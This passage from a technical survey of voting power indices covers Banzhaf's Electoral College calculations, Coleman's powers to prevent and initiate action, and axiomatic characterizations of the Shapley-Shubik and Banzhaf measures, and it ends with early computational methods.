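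Spatt also calculated how far the board departed from equal districts. Each Hempstead supervisor represented about 68 per cent more people than the average for the board and Glen Cove's about 89 per cent fewer, a total deviation of roughly 156 per cent. This calculation ignored the weights, so it would count against any weighted board whose towns differ much in size, even one with carefully chosen weights. The state court in 1967 had considered theoretical power the only relevant kind, whereas the federal courts rejected Banzhaf's method largely because it was theoretical. Banzhaf wrote to Spatt that the residents were right about the board but for the wrong reasons, and that neither side seemed to fully understand the technique.

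### One man, 3.312 votes

Banzhaf concluded that the Electoral College, which chooses the US president, favoured large states. Many people in the 1960s assumed that it favoured small states, which have more electoral votes per person because every state has at least three. The National Grange, which represented rural interests, defended the system for this reason.

Banzhaf calculated a citizen's power in two steps, much as Penrose had done. He first used a computer to go through the ways the fifty states and the District of Columbia could cast their electoral votes and find how often each state's bloc could change the result. He then multiplied that frequency by a resident's chance of deciding which candidate won the state. He used 1960 census populations in place of numbers of voters and reported the results relative to the District of Columbia, whose residents had the least power.

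| Place | Population, 1960 | Electoral votes | Relative power of a resident |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | 16,782,304 | 43 | 3.312 |
| California | 15,717,204 | 40 | 3.162 |
| Alaska | 226,167 | 3 | 1.838 |
| Delaware | 446,292 | 3 | 1.308 |
| Maine | 969,265 | 4 | 1.186 |
| District of Columbia | 763,956 | 3 | 1.000 |

Alaska and the District of Columbia had three electoral votes each, so they had equal power in the Electoral College. The District had 3.38 times Alaska's population, and the square root of 3.38 is 1.838, the figure for Alaska in the table. New York had about 74 times Alaska's population, so a New Yorker had between an eighth and a ninth of an Alaskan's chance of deciding the state's result. But New York's 43 votes gave it roughly fifteen and a half times Alaska's power in the Electoral College, so a New Yorker had 1.8 times an Alaskan's power overall.

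The advantage comes from the winner-take-all rule, under which a state gives all its electoral votes to one candidate. Banzhaf illustrated this with small groups of voters who must all vote the way the majority of their group prefers.

| Voters in the bloc | Chance that one of them decides how it votes | Chance × votes in the bloc |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 1.00 |
| 3 | 50% | 1.50 |
| 5 | 37.5% | 1.88 |
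| 7 | 31.3% | 2.19 |
| 9 | 27.3% | 2.46 |

Because of the square-root effect, members of a bloc gain from its size if the bloc's power is roughly proportional to its votes. The extra electoral votes given to small states reduce this advantage, but not enough to cancel it for the largest states.

Two of the reforms Congress was considering would have reversed the bias, and only a direct national vote would have given all voters equal power. If states divided their electoral votes in proportion to the popular vote, an Alaskan would have 5.2 times the power of a Californian. If most electors came from separate congressional districts, an Alaskan would have about three times the power of a New Yorker.

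The figure of 3.312 is somewhat misleading because the District of Columbia is unusual in having more people than several states that had four electoral votes. Among the states, the widest gap was between New York and Maine, at about 2.8 to 1. All the figures depend on the assumption that millions of voters behave like independent coin tosses, which *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work* later tested against election results. Banzhaf saw partial confirmation in how parties campaigned in large states and chose candidates from them, but conceded that they would spend more in large states anyway because more voters live there.

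### Coleman's two kinds of power

James Coleman, an American sociologist, also counted coalitions, apparently without having heard of Banzhaf. Coleman (1968), in *Control of Collectivities and the Power of a Collectivity to Act*, examined every possible set of supporters once, regardless of the order in which they voted. His 1971 article objected to the theory behind the Shapley-Shubik index. That theory treats a vote as a contest in which the winners divide something valuable, but most votes decide whether a group will take some action, such as passing a bill. The action affects everyone, and its supporters cannot divide the consequences among themselves as they like. Coleman allowed for exceptions, such as a party convention, where the winning candidate has jobs and favours for the delegations that gave their support.

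Coleman first defined the power of the whole group to act as the share of all coalitions that win. In the committee [4; 3, 2, 1], three of the eight coalitions win, so this power is 3/8. He then defined two powers for each member. The power to prevent action is the chance that the member is critical when a motion passes, and the power to initiate action is the chance that the member could change the result when a motion fails.

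In the committee, A is critical in all three winning coalitions, so its power to prevent action is 1. B is critical in one of the three. A could turn three of the five losing coalitions into winning ones by joining, and B could turn one.

| Member | Power to prevent | Power to initiate | Banzhaf measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3/5 | 3/4 |
| B | 1/3 | 1/5 | 1/4 |
| C | 1/3 | 1/5 | 1/4 |

The Banzhaf measure is a weighted sum of the two powers, with the power to prevent weighted by the share of coalitions that win and the power to initiate by the share that lose. For A, this is 3/8 × 1 + 5/8 × 3/5 = 3/4. For B, it is 3/8 × 1/3 + 5/8 × 1/5 = 1/4. The same holds in any simple game. If a member has s swings and W of the 2ⁿ coalitions win, the power to prevent is s/W and the power to initiate is s/(2ⁿ − W). Each weighted term is then s/2ⁿ, and the two add up to s/2ⁿ⁻¹, which is ψ. Felsenthal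 and Machover find it puzzling that Coleman did not take this step.

Separating the power to prevent action from the power to initiate it is useful when motions seldom pass. In the original Security Council of eleven members, only 57 of the 2,048 possible coalitions could pass a resolution, counting an abstention as a no, so the council's power to act was 2.8 per cent. A permanent member's Banzhaf measure was 5.6 per cent, which seems low for a country with a veto. The measure combines a power to prevent of 100 per cent with a power to initiate of only 2.9 per cent. Coleman found that the council was almost paralysed from the start and that enlarging it reduced its power to act further. With fifteen members and a quota of nine, 848 of the 32,768 possible coalitions win, or 2.6 per cent.

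### Influence or a share of the prize

Coleman's objection had little effect at the time. In 1998, Felsenthal, Machover and a co-author gave the two kinds of power their current names. They used "I-power" for the influence that Penrose, Banzhaf and Coleman measured, and "P-power" for the expected share of a prize, which the Shapley-Shubik index estimates.

The two ideas imply different reasons for voting. As Felsenthal and Machover describe it, people who care about policy vote for each bill if they like it, regardless of the voting rule or what the others intend to do. People who want a share of the prize bargain before the vote, because they need to be on the winning side and to get as much as they can for joining it. This bargaining requires enforceable agreements. In a secret ballot nobody can check whether the others kept their word, yet a member of a body that votes in secret surely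 has some voting power.

The case for treating power as influence is strongest when a decision affects everyone. A Security Council resolution or a law against pollution has consequences for its opponents as well as its supporters, and there is no prize to divide. The idea of a prize is more natural when parties bargain over ministries in a coalition government, but the Banzhaf measure can then assign shares that total more than the prize. If the members of [4; 3, 2, 1] were dividing £1 million, their measures of 3/4, 1/4 and 1/4 would give them £1.25 million in total. The Shapley-Shubik index would divide exactly £1 million, with about £667,000 for A and £167,000 for each of the others. Many votes have elements of both influence and a prize. A county budget sets policy, but it also divides money among the towns, and supervisors can trade votes over who gets what.

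Felsenthal and Machover go further and doubt that P-power is a coherent idea, because game theory has no convincing general account of how more than two players would bargain. This is a serious objection to relying on the exact shares. But where there is a prize to divide, someone still has to estimate the shares, and the objection does not make a measure of influence a better estimate of them.

Mixing up the two ideas produced at least one new index. In 1978 the political scientist Michael Laver criticised the geographer Ron Johnston for using the Banzhaf index, arguing that parties that can each destroy a coalition should have to share the profits. Johnston replied that they were discussing different kinds of power, but he partly gave in and divided one point among all the critical members of each coalition, where Banzhaf had given each a full point. Felsenthal and Machover consider the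 result incoherent because it adjusts a measure of influence as if it were a share of the profits.

### Why normalising misleads

The belief that power is a share of something also encouraged researchers to rescale the Banzhaf measure so that the members' figures add to 1. Felsenthal and Machover do not know who first did this, but it was not Banzhaf, who was interested only in ratios. In [4; 3, 2, 1] the measures total 5/4, so the normalised Banzhaf index is 3/5 for A and 1/5 each for B and C. Comparisons within one committee under one rule remain valid after rescaling, so A is still three times as powerful as B.

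Suppose a committee of four uses the rule [3; 1, 1, 1, 0]. The first three members must all agree, and the fourth is null. The first member's Banzhaf measure is 1/4, as in a committee of three that requires unanimity. If the fourth member is given a vote, the rule becomes [3; 1, 1, 1, 1]. The first member is then critical when exactly two of the other three vote yes, which happens in three cases out of eight, so the measure rises to 3/8.

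| Rule | First member's Banzhaf measure | Total for all members | First member's normalised index |
|---|---|---|---|
| [3; 1, 1, 1, 0] | 1/4 | 3/4 | 1/3 |
| [3; 1, 1, 1, 1] | 3/8 | 3/2 | 1/4 |

The first member can change the result more often under the new rule, because it no longer needs the agreement of two particular colleagues. But its normalised index falls because the total across all members has doubled. Anyone who used that index to measure influence would wrongly conclude that the member had lost some. The Shapley-Shubik index also falls from 1/3 to 1/4, which makes sense if there is a prize, since four members rather than three can now expect an equal share.

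The same thing happened in Europe when Spain and Portugal joined the Community in 1986. Felsenthal and Machover point out that Ireland's normalised index rose even though its Banzhaf measure fell, as did every other existing member's. The index rose because Ireland's measure fell by less than most of the others.

Even the standard in *Iannucci* depends on normalising. Fuld wrote that on a 20-member board where each member has one vote, each has 5 per cent of the voting power. If a motion needs 11 votes, each member can change the result in 17.6 per cent of cases. The 5 per cent is each member's share of the board's total voting power.

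Normalising also removes the difference between Coleman's two powers. In [4; 3, 2, 1], the powers to prevent action are 1, 1/3 and 1/3, and the powers to initiate it are 3/5, 1/5 and 1/5. Rescaled to add up to 1, both become 3/5, 1/5 and 1/5, the same as the normalised Banzhaf index. This happens in every simple game because all three measures divide the same swing counts by different constants. The rescaling removes what was new in Coleman's work, including the fact that A has a veto, but researchers in the 1970s who noticed the agreement took it as a sign that he had only repeated Banzhaf's work.

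## Axioms and probability models that single out each index, since 1975

Swings and pivots are two of many things one could count to measure players' power in a game. Game theorists often defend their choice of measure by listing properties it ought to have, called axioms, and proving that no other measure has them all. Another approach is to assume something about how people vote and calculate each voter's chance of changing the result.

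### Shapley's axioms

Shapley introduced his value in 1953 with axioms that textbooks now usually list as four. Efficiency requires the players' values to add up to what the full coalition earns. Symmetry requires equal values for two players who make the same marginal contribution to every coalition that contains neither of them. The null player axiom gives zero to a player who adds nothing to any coalition. Additivity requires that when two games are combined by adding what each coalition earns in them, each player's value is the sum of its values in the two games. *Shapley value*, in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics, lists only three axioms because it combines efficiency with the null player axiom, requiring the values of the players in any coalition that contains every non-null player to add up to what that coalition earns.

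The proof that only one value satisfies these axioms uses unanimity games. In the unanimity game u_T, a coalition earns 1 if it contains every member of T and 0 otherwise. Everyone outside T is a null player and the members of T are interchangeable, so the first three axioms give each member 1/|T|. Every other game is a sum of multiples of unanimity games. The multiple for each T is

c_T = Σ (−1)^(|T| − |S|) × v(S),

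where the sum runs over all coalitions S inside T. Additivity then determines every player's value. In the earlier example, where A earns 4 alone, B earns 3 alone and the two earn 10 together, the game is 4u_A + 3u_B + 3u_AB. A gets 4 plus half of the last 3, which is 5.5, and B gets 4.5.

The committee [4; 3, 2, 1] is u_AB + u_AC − u_ABC. The coalitions AB and AC each get 1, and the full committee gets 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. A's value is 1/2 + 1/2 − 1/3 = 2/3, and B's is 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6.

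Neyman (1989), in *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value*, showed that the axioms single out the Shapley value of a given game even when they are applied only to games built by adding and subtracting its subgames, in which only some of the players can contribute. Additivity therefore need not bring in unrelated games. For the committee, the subgames u_AB and u_AC and the committee game itself are enough, because u_ABC equals u_AB + u_AC minus the committee game.

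Even these few games are not all voting games. In u_AB + u_AC, the full committee has the value 2, which is neither a win nor a loss. The sum of any two simple games has this problem, because the full coalition wins in both. Kurz, Moyouwou and Touyem (2019) note in *An Axiomatization of the Shapley-Shubik Index for Interval Decisions* that a combination of simple games with arbitrary multiples is almost never a simple game. Additivity therefore has no effect on a measure that covers only simple games.

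The proof that Shapley and Shubik cited in 1954 therefore does not rule out other voting indices. The normalised Banzhaf index is a counterexample to their claim. Its figures add up to 1, interchangeable players get the same figure and null players get zero, yet it gives A 3/5 of the power in the committee rather than 2/3.

### Dubey's transfer axiom

In 1975 the game theorist Pradeep Dubey replaced additivity with an axiom that works for voting. Two voting rules v and w can combine in two ways. In v ∨ w, a coalition wins if it wins under at least one of the rules, and in v ∧ w it wins only if it wins under both. Both combinations are simple games. The transfer axiom requires

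φ(v ∨ w) + φ(v ∧ w) = φ(v) + φ(w).

A coalition wins in the committee if it contains A and B or A and C, so the committee is u_AB ∨ u_AC. A coalition that satisfies both conditions contains all three players, so u_AB ∧ u_AC is u_ABC. The transfer axiom therefore makes each player's power in the committee equal to its power in u_AB, plus its power in u_AC, minus its power in u_ABC. The arithmetic is the same as before, but every game in it is now a possible voting rule.

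The same method works for every simple game, because a coalition wins exactly when it contains at least one minimal winning coalition. A player's power is the sum of its powers in the unanimity games for all the minimal winning coalitions, minus its powers in the games for the unions of two of them, plus its powers in the games for the unions of three, and so on. *Self-Duality and Transfer in Voting Games* (Abe, 2026) proves this formula by adding one minimal winning coalition at a time.

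*Axiomatizations for the Shapley-Shubik power index* (Kurz, Moyouwou and Touyem, 2020) gives an example with more overlap, [4; 3, 2, 1, 1]. The minimal winning coalitions are {1, 2}, {1, 3}, {1, 4} and {2, 3, 4}, so the formula has fifteen terms. Eight of them refer to the full committee and cancel out. Player 1 is in the three pairs and in the three remaining unions, {1, 2, 3}, {1, 2, 4} and {1, 3, 4}. Player 1's Shapley-Shubik index is therefore 3 × 1/2 − 3 × 1/3 = 1/2, which leaves 1/6 for each of the others.

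*Compound voting and the Banzhaf index* (Dubey, Einy and Haimanko, 2005) explains the axiom in more intuitive terms. If a rule change allows more coalitions to win, its effect on each player's power must depend only on which coalitions were added. Suppose A and C gain the right to pass a motion without B. If passing a motion previously required both A and B, the new rule is [4; 3, 2, 1]. If it previously required all three, the new rule requires only A and C. Both changes add only the coalition AC, so A's power should rise by the same amount in each case.

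| Measure of A's power | If A and B had to agree before | If all three had to agree before |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley-Shubik index | 1/2 to 2/3 (up 1/6) | 1/3 to 1/2 (up 1/6) |
| Banzhaf measure | 1/2 to 3/4 (up 1/4) | 1/4 to 1/2 (up 1/4) |
| Normalised Banzhaf index | 1/2 to 3/5 (up 1/10) | 1/3 to 1/2 (up 1/6) |

The normalised Banzhaf index fails the test, so Dubey's axioms exclude it. Kurz (2018) notes in *Importance in Systems with Interval Decisions* that the unnormalised Banzhaf measure passes. Efficiency excludes that measure because its values in the committee sum to 5/4 rather than 1.

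Felsenthal and Machover do not find the transfer axiom at all compelling for a measure of voting power. The axiom is natural for a count of swings, because making a particular coalition win creates and removes the same swings under any rule. It is less obvious for shares of a prize, because how much A can gain in bargaining from a deal with C may well depend on whether A could already make a deal with B.

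### Axioms for the Banzhaf measure

*Mathematical Properties of the Banzhaf Power Index* (Dubey and Shapley, 1979) gives a parallel set of axioms for the Banzhaf index. It keeps symmetry, the null player property and transfer but replaces efficiency with the requirement that the players' powers add up to the total number of swings in the game, divided by 2ⁿ⁻¹.

Under the new total, each member of T in a unanimity game gets 1/2^(|T| − 1), the probability that all the other members vote yes. The two measures agree when T has one or two members, but a member of a group of three gets 1/3 on the Shapley-Shubik index and 1/4 on the Banzhaf measure. In a group of ten, the figures are 1/10 and 1/512. The transfer axiom again extends these figures to every other voting game. In the committee, A gets 1/2 + 1/2 − 1/4 = 3/4 and B gets 1/2 − 1/4 = 1/4. *Alternative axiomatic characterizations of the Shapley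 and Banzhaf values* (Feltkamp, 1995) extends both sets of axioms to games in general.

The new axiom is a weak argument for the Banzhaf measure, because nobody would require the total to equal the number of swings unless they already thought swings were the right thing to count. Later authors looked for a replacement whose appeal depended less on that belief.

Dubey, Einy and Haimanko's composition axiom applies to indirect voting, in which voters choose delegates who then vote in an assembly. It requires a voter's power to equal the voter's power over the delegate multiplied by the delegate's power in the assembly. Penrose and Banzhaf both calculated citizens' power this way. The Banzhaf measure is the only one that satisfies this axiom, transfer, and the requirement that nobody has negative power and somebody has positive power.

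The Shapley-Shubik index does not satisfy the rule that a voter's power in a two-level vote equals the voter's power over a delegate times that delegate's power. Suppose two delegates must agree. One decides alone, and the other can vote yes only if two voters agree. Three people must then agree, so each has a third of the power on the Shapley-Shubik index. Multiplying the powers at the two levels gives each of the two voters only 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, which is their Banzhaf measure.

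### Merging two players

*An axiomatization of the Banzhaf value* (Lehrer, 1988) replaces Dubey and Shapley's axiom about the total with a property about two players merging into one. In *Amalgamating players, symmetry, and the Banzhaf value*, Casajus (2010) describes the second player as sitting on the first one's shoulders, so the second is present in a coalition whenever the first is. The merged player's power must equal the sum of the two players' powers before the merger.

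In [4; 3, 2, 1], merging B and C produces [4; 3, 3], where both remaining players must agree.

| Measure | B plus C, before | B and C as one player | A, before | A, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banzhaf measure | 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2 | 1/2 | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| Shapley-Shubik index | 1/6 + 1/6 = 1/3 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/2 |

B and C gain nothing from the merger on the Banzhaf measure, though A loses a third of its power. On the Shapley-Shubik index, the merger moves a sixth of the total power from A to B and C.

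The Banzhaf measure always has this property. For any coalition S of the other players, j is equally likely to be present or absent when i joins, so i's average contribution is half of v(S with i) − v(S) plus half of v(S with both) − v(S with j). The same is true of j with the roles reversed. Adding the two averages cancels the terms in which only one of them is present, leaving v(S with both) − v(S), which is what the merged player contributes. The Shapley value weights the two cases differently, so the terms do not cancel.

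The rule covers mergers of only two players at a time, so a bloc of three can lose power, as France, Germany and Belgium would have in 1958. Merging France and Germany preserves their total of 0.625 but reduces Belgium's measure from 3/16 to 1/8, so the total for the three falls from 0.8125 to 0.75. Casajus contrasts this rule with efficiency, which preserves the total when all the players merge into one but not necessarily when only two do.

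A merger can also reduce the merging players' combined share of power. If three equal players must all agree, any two of them together have 2/3 of the Shapley-Shubik power. If those two merge, they become one of two players who must agree, and their share falls to 1/2.

Lehrer's property nearly determines the index on its own. Merging A and B, or A and C, creates a dictator, with a power of 1. Merging B and C leaves two players who must agree, each with a power of 1/2. These three totals determine the individual powers: A has half of 1 + 1 − 1/2, which is 3/4, and B and C have 1/4 each. In larger games, players can be merged repeatedly until only two remain.

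Casajus found that symmetry follows from merging, so it does not need to be an axiom. Suppose A, B and C must all agree, and their unknown powers are a, b and c. Merging C into A leaves a game in which A and B must both agree, and A has power a + c. Merging C into B leaves the same game, in which B has power b + c. Merging the two remaining players makes a dictator, whose power is 1, so (a + c) + (b + c) = 1, or a + b + 2c = 1. The same argument with A or B in place of C gives 2a + b + c = 1 and a + 2b + c = 1. The only solution is 1/4 for each, so two players who must agree have 1/2 each.

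The only other axiom needed is that a player who adds to every coalition exactly what it is worth alone gets that amount. For voting rules, these two axioms suffice as long as two coalitions with no members in common cannot both win. Casajus concedes that several earlier lists of axioms were therefore longer than necessary, including one he had previously said could not be shortened.

### Other substitutes for additivity and efficiency

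Young (1982) did without additivity in a different way in *Axiomatizing the Shapley Value Without Linearity*, a working paper that he published in a journal in 1985. His axiom, strong monotonicity, requires that a player's value not fall from one game to another if none of the player's marginal contributions is smaller in the second game. He proved that the Shapley value is the only efficient and symmetric value that satisfies this axiom.

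The proof needs only one consequence of the axiom, that a player's value depends solely on its own marginal contributions. In the committee, u_AB + u_AC − u_ABC, removing u_AC does not affect B's marginal contributions, so B has the same value in u_AB − u_ABC. Removing u_AB from this second game does not affect C's contributions, so C has the same value there as in −u_ABC, where three interchangeable players share −1. C therefore gets −1/3 in u_AB − u_ABC. The full coalition earns 0 in that game, which leaves 1/3 for A and B. They are interchangeable there, so B gets 1/6, both in that game and in the committee. By the same argument C gets 1/6 in the committee, and efficiency leaves 2/3 for A.

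Strong monotonicity is easier to defend than additivity. Giving players more when their contributions grow seems fair, whereas it is hard to say why the sum of two unrelated games should matter. But strong monotonicity does not favour the Shapley value over the Banzhaf value, because both average a player's own marginal contributions. *On an Axiomatization of the Banzhaf Value without the Additivity Axiom* (Nowak, 1997) kept Young's requirement about marginal contributions, replaced efficiency with Lehrer's merging property, and obtained the Banzhaf value.

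Efficiency is a strong requirement when comparing power under different rules, because it fixes the total in advance. *Characterization of the Shapley-Shubik Power Index Without the Efficiency Axiom* (Einy and Haimanko, 2011) replaces it with a weaker condition called gain-loss, which requires that if one player's power rises after a change in the rules, some other player's power must fall. Gain-loss singles out the Shapley-Shubik index when combined with transfer, symmetry, and a power of 1 for a dictator and 0 for null players.

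The Banzhaf measure does not satisfy gain-loss, since switching from unanimity to majority rule raises it for every member of a three-member committee with equal votes. This would be a fault in a measure of shares, but the Banzhaf measure is of influence, which can increase for everyone at once.

Einy and Haimanko also describe an interpretation by the economist Alvin Roth, in which an index measures how much someone would like to play a given role. Under the Shapley-Shubik index, being one of three players who must all agree is worth the same as a lottery with a one-third chance of being a dictator and a two-thirds chance of being a null player. Under the Banzhaf measure, the equivalent lottery has a one-quarter chance of being a dictator.

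Abe weakens transfer instead. A coalition wins in the dual of a voting game if it can block a motion in the original game, meaning that the players outside it cannot pass the motion on their own. In the committee, A can block a motion alone, and B and C can block one together, so the minimal winning coalitions of the dual are {A} and {B, C}. Self-duality requires each player to have the same power in both games.

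With this axiom, Abe needs transfer only for games in which nobody has a veto. Every other voting game either is the dual of a game without a veto or has a dictator, whose power the other axioms determine. The committee shows why self-duality is necessary. A has a veto there, so the weaker transfer axiom does not apply to that game. An index could give each player 1/3 in the committee and agree with the Shapley-Shubik index in every other game. It would satisfy all of Abe's axioms except self-duality, because A would still have 2/3 in the dual.

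The Banzhaf measure also satisfies self-duality, since a player has as many swings in the dual as in the original. Coleman's two kinds of power do not satisfy it because taking the dual swaps them, so A's power to prevent action becomes 3/5 and its power to initiate action becomes 1. An axiom that treats passing and blocking alike is reasonable for an overall measure of power, but it rules out any index that separates the two, as Coleman wanted to do.

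### Owen's function

In 1972 the mathematician Guillermo Owen found a formula that contains both values. Suppose A, B and C vote yes independently with probabilities a, b and c. The committee passes a motion if A votes yes and at least one of the others does too, so the probability is

f = a(b + c − bc).

Owen called such a function the multilinear extension of the game. "Multilinear" means that f changes at a constant rate with each probability when the others stay fixed. The function extends the original game because setting each probability to 0 or 1 gives the value of a coalition. For example, f is 1 when a = b = 1 and c = 0, since A and B win together.

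The slope of f with respect to a is b + c − bc. This is the probability that at least one of B and C votes yes, which is also the probability that A is critical. When all three probabilities are 1/2, the slope is 1/2 + 1/2 − 1/4 = 3/4, which is A's Banzhaf measure.

For the Shapley-Shubik index, let the players share a single probability t that rises from 0 to 1. The slope for A is then 2t − t², and its average over that range is

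∫ (2t − t²) dt = 1 − 1/3 = 2/3.

For B the slope is a(1 − c), the probability that A votes yes and C votes no. It is 1/4 when a and c are both one half. Along the diagonal it equals t(1 − t), which averages 1/6.

The average along the diagonal gives the Shapley value because it is equivalent to an average over random orders of the players. If each player arrives at a random moment between time 0 and time 1, all orders of arrival are equally likely. A player who arrives at time t finds each of the others already there with probability t. The probability that exactly the members of a coalition S are already there is the average over t of t^|S| × (1 − t)^(n − |S| − 1), which equals |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!, the weight in Shapley's formula.

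The figures for unanimity games also follow from Owen's function f. If k players must all agree, f is the product of their k probabilities, and the slope for each player is the product of the other k − 1. The Banzhaf value is this slope when every probability is one half, which is 1/2ᵏ⁻¹. If every probability equals t, the slope is tᵏ⁻¹, and its average as t runs from 0 to 1 is the Shapley-Shubik value, 1/k.

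### Straffin's two kinds of voters

In 1977 the mathematician Philip Straffin used the same calculation to describe how people might vote. Each voter has an unknown probability of voting yes, equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Under the independence assumption, each voter's probability is drawn separately. Under the homogeneity assumption, a single draw applies to everyone, as if all the voters judged a proposal by the same standards.

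A voter's chance of being critical is the Banzhaf measure under independence, where each voter's probability of voting yes is drawn separately, and the Shapley-Shubik index under homogeneity, where all voters share one draw. With separate draws, each probability averages 1/2, and because the function is multilinear, one can evaluate its slope with every probability set to 1/2. With a shared draw, one must average the slope along the diagonal, where all the probabilities are equal.

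The two assumptions produce very different voting patterns. With three voters, the chance that all vote yes is 1/8 under independence and 1/4 under homogeneity, because homogeneity makes zero, one, two and three yes votes equally likely. With a hundred voters, the chance is 1 in 101 under homogeneity and practically zero under independence.

Straffin's result shows that the Shapley-Shubik index can be derived as a measure of influence, without any prize to divide. Felsenthal and Machover accept the derivation but object that it makes the voters behave like clones. They think a measure that assumes this no longer describes the voting rule alone. The objection is fair if the aim is to assess a constitution before anyone knows who will vote under it. It matters less for an existing body whose members respond to proposals in similar ways.

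Straffin's approach also allows mixed cases, in which some voters share a probability and others do not. The committee then has five possible patterns.

| Voters who share a probability | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| B and C | 2/3 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| A and B | 3/4 | 1/4 | 1/6 |
| A and C | 3/4 | 1/6 | 1/4 |
| All three | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |

B and C have identical roles in the rules, but their powers differ if only one of them tends to vote like A. C is critical when A votes yes and B votes no, which happens less often if A and B tend to agree.

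Besides shared probabilities, a roll call can also lead to the Shapley-Shubik index. In *Generalized roll-call model for the Shapley-Shubik index*, Kurz (2016) has a clerk call the voters in random order, and each answers yes or no. Here the pivot is the voter whose answer settles whether the motion passes or fails. If everyone in the committee votes no, for instance, A is the pivot whenever it comes first or second, because its veto defeats the motion. If A comes last, the other two have already defeated it. A is therefore the pivot in four of the six orders, just as when everyone votes yes.

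Felsenthal and Machover proved in 1996 that the chance of being the pivot in this model equals the Shapley-Shubik index when voters answer independently and all have the same probability of voting yes, whatever that probability is. Kurz gives a direct proof by counting cases and shows that the voters need not answer independently, as long as the chance of any set of answers depends only on how many of them are yes. Kurz and Napel later proved that no other probability distribution over the answers gives the index in every game.

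Both indices are therefore compatible with independent coin tosses. The Banzhaf measure is the chance that a voter could change the result after everyone else has voted, and the Shapley-Shubik index is the chance that a voter settles it during a roll call in random order. Someone who thinks voters are independent can still choose the Shapley-Shubik index, but needs a reason to care about who settles a result first.

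### Semivalues

Both indices belong to a larger family, which Dubey, Abraham Neyman and Robert Weber introduced in 1981 and called semivalues. A semivalue is a weighted average of a player's marginal contributions in which the weight depends only on the size of the coalition:

φᵢ = Σ p_|S| × [v(S with i) − v(S)].

The weights cannot be negative and must sum to 1 over all coalitions of the other players. The Shapley and Banzhaf weights are two of many possible choices.

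With three players, the weights for joining zero, one or two others are p₀, p₁ and p₂, where p₀ + 2p₁ + p₂ = 1. In the committee, A has power 2p₁ + p₂, and B and C each have power p₁.

| Semivalue | p₀ | p₁ | p₂ | A | B and C, each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/6 |
| Banzhaf value | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 1/4 |
| Each votes yes with probability 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.09 |
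| Only joining everyone else counts | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The last semivalue only identifies players with a veto. The one above it comes from Owen's function with all the probabilities set to 0.9. It gives A almost all the power, because A's support is nearly always necessary when the others are very likely to vote yes.

Einy and Haimanko show that any index satisfying transfer, symmetry and the null player property must weight coalitions by size in this way, though the weights need not be positive or add up to 1. An index for n players therefore involves n numbers, which those three axioms leave unrestricted. Efficiency determines them all and gives Shapley's weights. If all three players must agree, each has power p₂, so 3p₂ = 1 and p₂ = 1/3. In the committee, the powers add up to 4p₁ + p₂ = 1, so p₁ = 1/6. The weights' total then gives p₀ = 1/3.

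*The axiom of equivalence to individual power and the Banzhaf index* (Haimanko, 2018) uses a different condition to select the Banzhaf measure from the family. The combined power of any two players must equal the power of some single player in some voting game. Lehrer's property implies this, because the merged player is one such player, but Haimanko's condition also allows games unrelated to the merger.

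### A gift of votes that increases power

A measure can satisfy several reasonable axioms and still give strange results. In *The Measurement of Voting Power* (1998), Felsenthal and Machover discuss several such results, including what they call the donation paradox, in which a member's index rises after it gives away votes.

Suppose a committee uses the rule [8; 5, 3, 1, 1, 1], and the largest member gives one vote to the second largest. The new rule is [8; 4, 4, 1, 1, 1].

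| | Before the gift | After the gift |
|---|---|---|
| Donor's votes | 5 | 4 |
| Donor's swings, out of 16 coalitions | 9 | 8 |
| Swings of all five members | 19 | 16 |
| Donor's Banzhaf measure | 56.3% | 50% |
| Donor's normalised Banzhaf index | 47.4% | 50% |
| Donor's Shapley-Shubik index | 55% | 50% |

Before the gift, the donor could pass a motion with the second largest member or with all three small ones. Afterwards, a motion needs both large members, and the three small ones are null. The donor has one fewer swing, but its normalised index rises because the total number of swings falls by a larger proportion.

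Felsenthal and Machover argue that an index of shares in a prize should never rise for a member who gives votes away, because a member who could gain this way would already have had that option in the bargaining. They count the paradox against the normalised Banzhaf index as a measure of such shares. It does not count against the Banzhaf measure as a measure of influence, because the donor's value falls from 9/16 to 8/16, as it should. The donor's Shapley-Shubik index also falls.

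Other researchers doubt that tests of this kind can settle which measure is best. One common test is that a member with more votes must never have less power than one with fewer. Both main indices pass it in every weighted voting game, but Straffin's mixed cases do not. If A and C share a probability in [4; 3, 2, 1] and B does not, B has a power of 1/6 with two votes, while C has 1/4 with one. This result is reasonable because it follows from how the three members vote, and a measure that takes their behaviour into account should reflect it.

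Laruelle and Valenciano (2005), in *A critical reappraisal of some voting power paradoxes*, examine the postulates proposed as natural requirements for a measure of voting power, and doubt that most of them help much in telling good measures from bad ones. The donation paradox is a stronger case than most, because the gift plainly worsens the donor's position. Every coalition that wins with the donor after the gift also won with it before.

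## How hard the indices are to compute, and how it is done

Finding A's power in the committee [4; 3, 2, 1] requires checking only four coalitions of the other members. The Electoral College has 51 members, counting the District of Columbia, so finding one member's power requires checking 2⁵⁰ coalitions, or about 1.1 quadrillion. A computer that checked a billion of them every second would take 13 days for each member. Checking every order of the members is infeasible, since there are 51! orders, a number with 67 digits.

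Irwin Mann and Lloyd Shapley, working for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, first dealt with this by sampling. Their memorandum *Values of Large Games, IV* (1960) estimated the states' Shapley-Shubik indices from random orders. Matsui and Matsui, in *A Survey of Algorithms for Calculating Power Indices of Weighted Majority Games*, describe the most effective version, a "cycling scheme" that gets many orders from each shuffle. To estimate one state's power, the scheme puts the other 50 members in random order and inserts the state at each of the 51 possible positions. It then moves the first of the 50 to the end and repeats the insertions, until every rotation has been used. One shuffle produces 50 × 51 = 2,550 orders. In the committee, B and C have only two orders, which are rotations of each other, so a single shuffle covers all six orders and gives A's index exactly.

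Two years later, Mann and Shapley calculated the indices exactly in *Values of Large Games, VI* (1962) and confirmed that the Electoral College favoured the larger states. According to *Banzhaf Power Index*, a web page at the University of North Carolina, they also did one of the two calculations behind Banzhaf's later analysis of the Electoral College.

### Coalitions as terms of a polynomial

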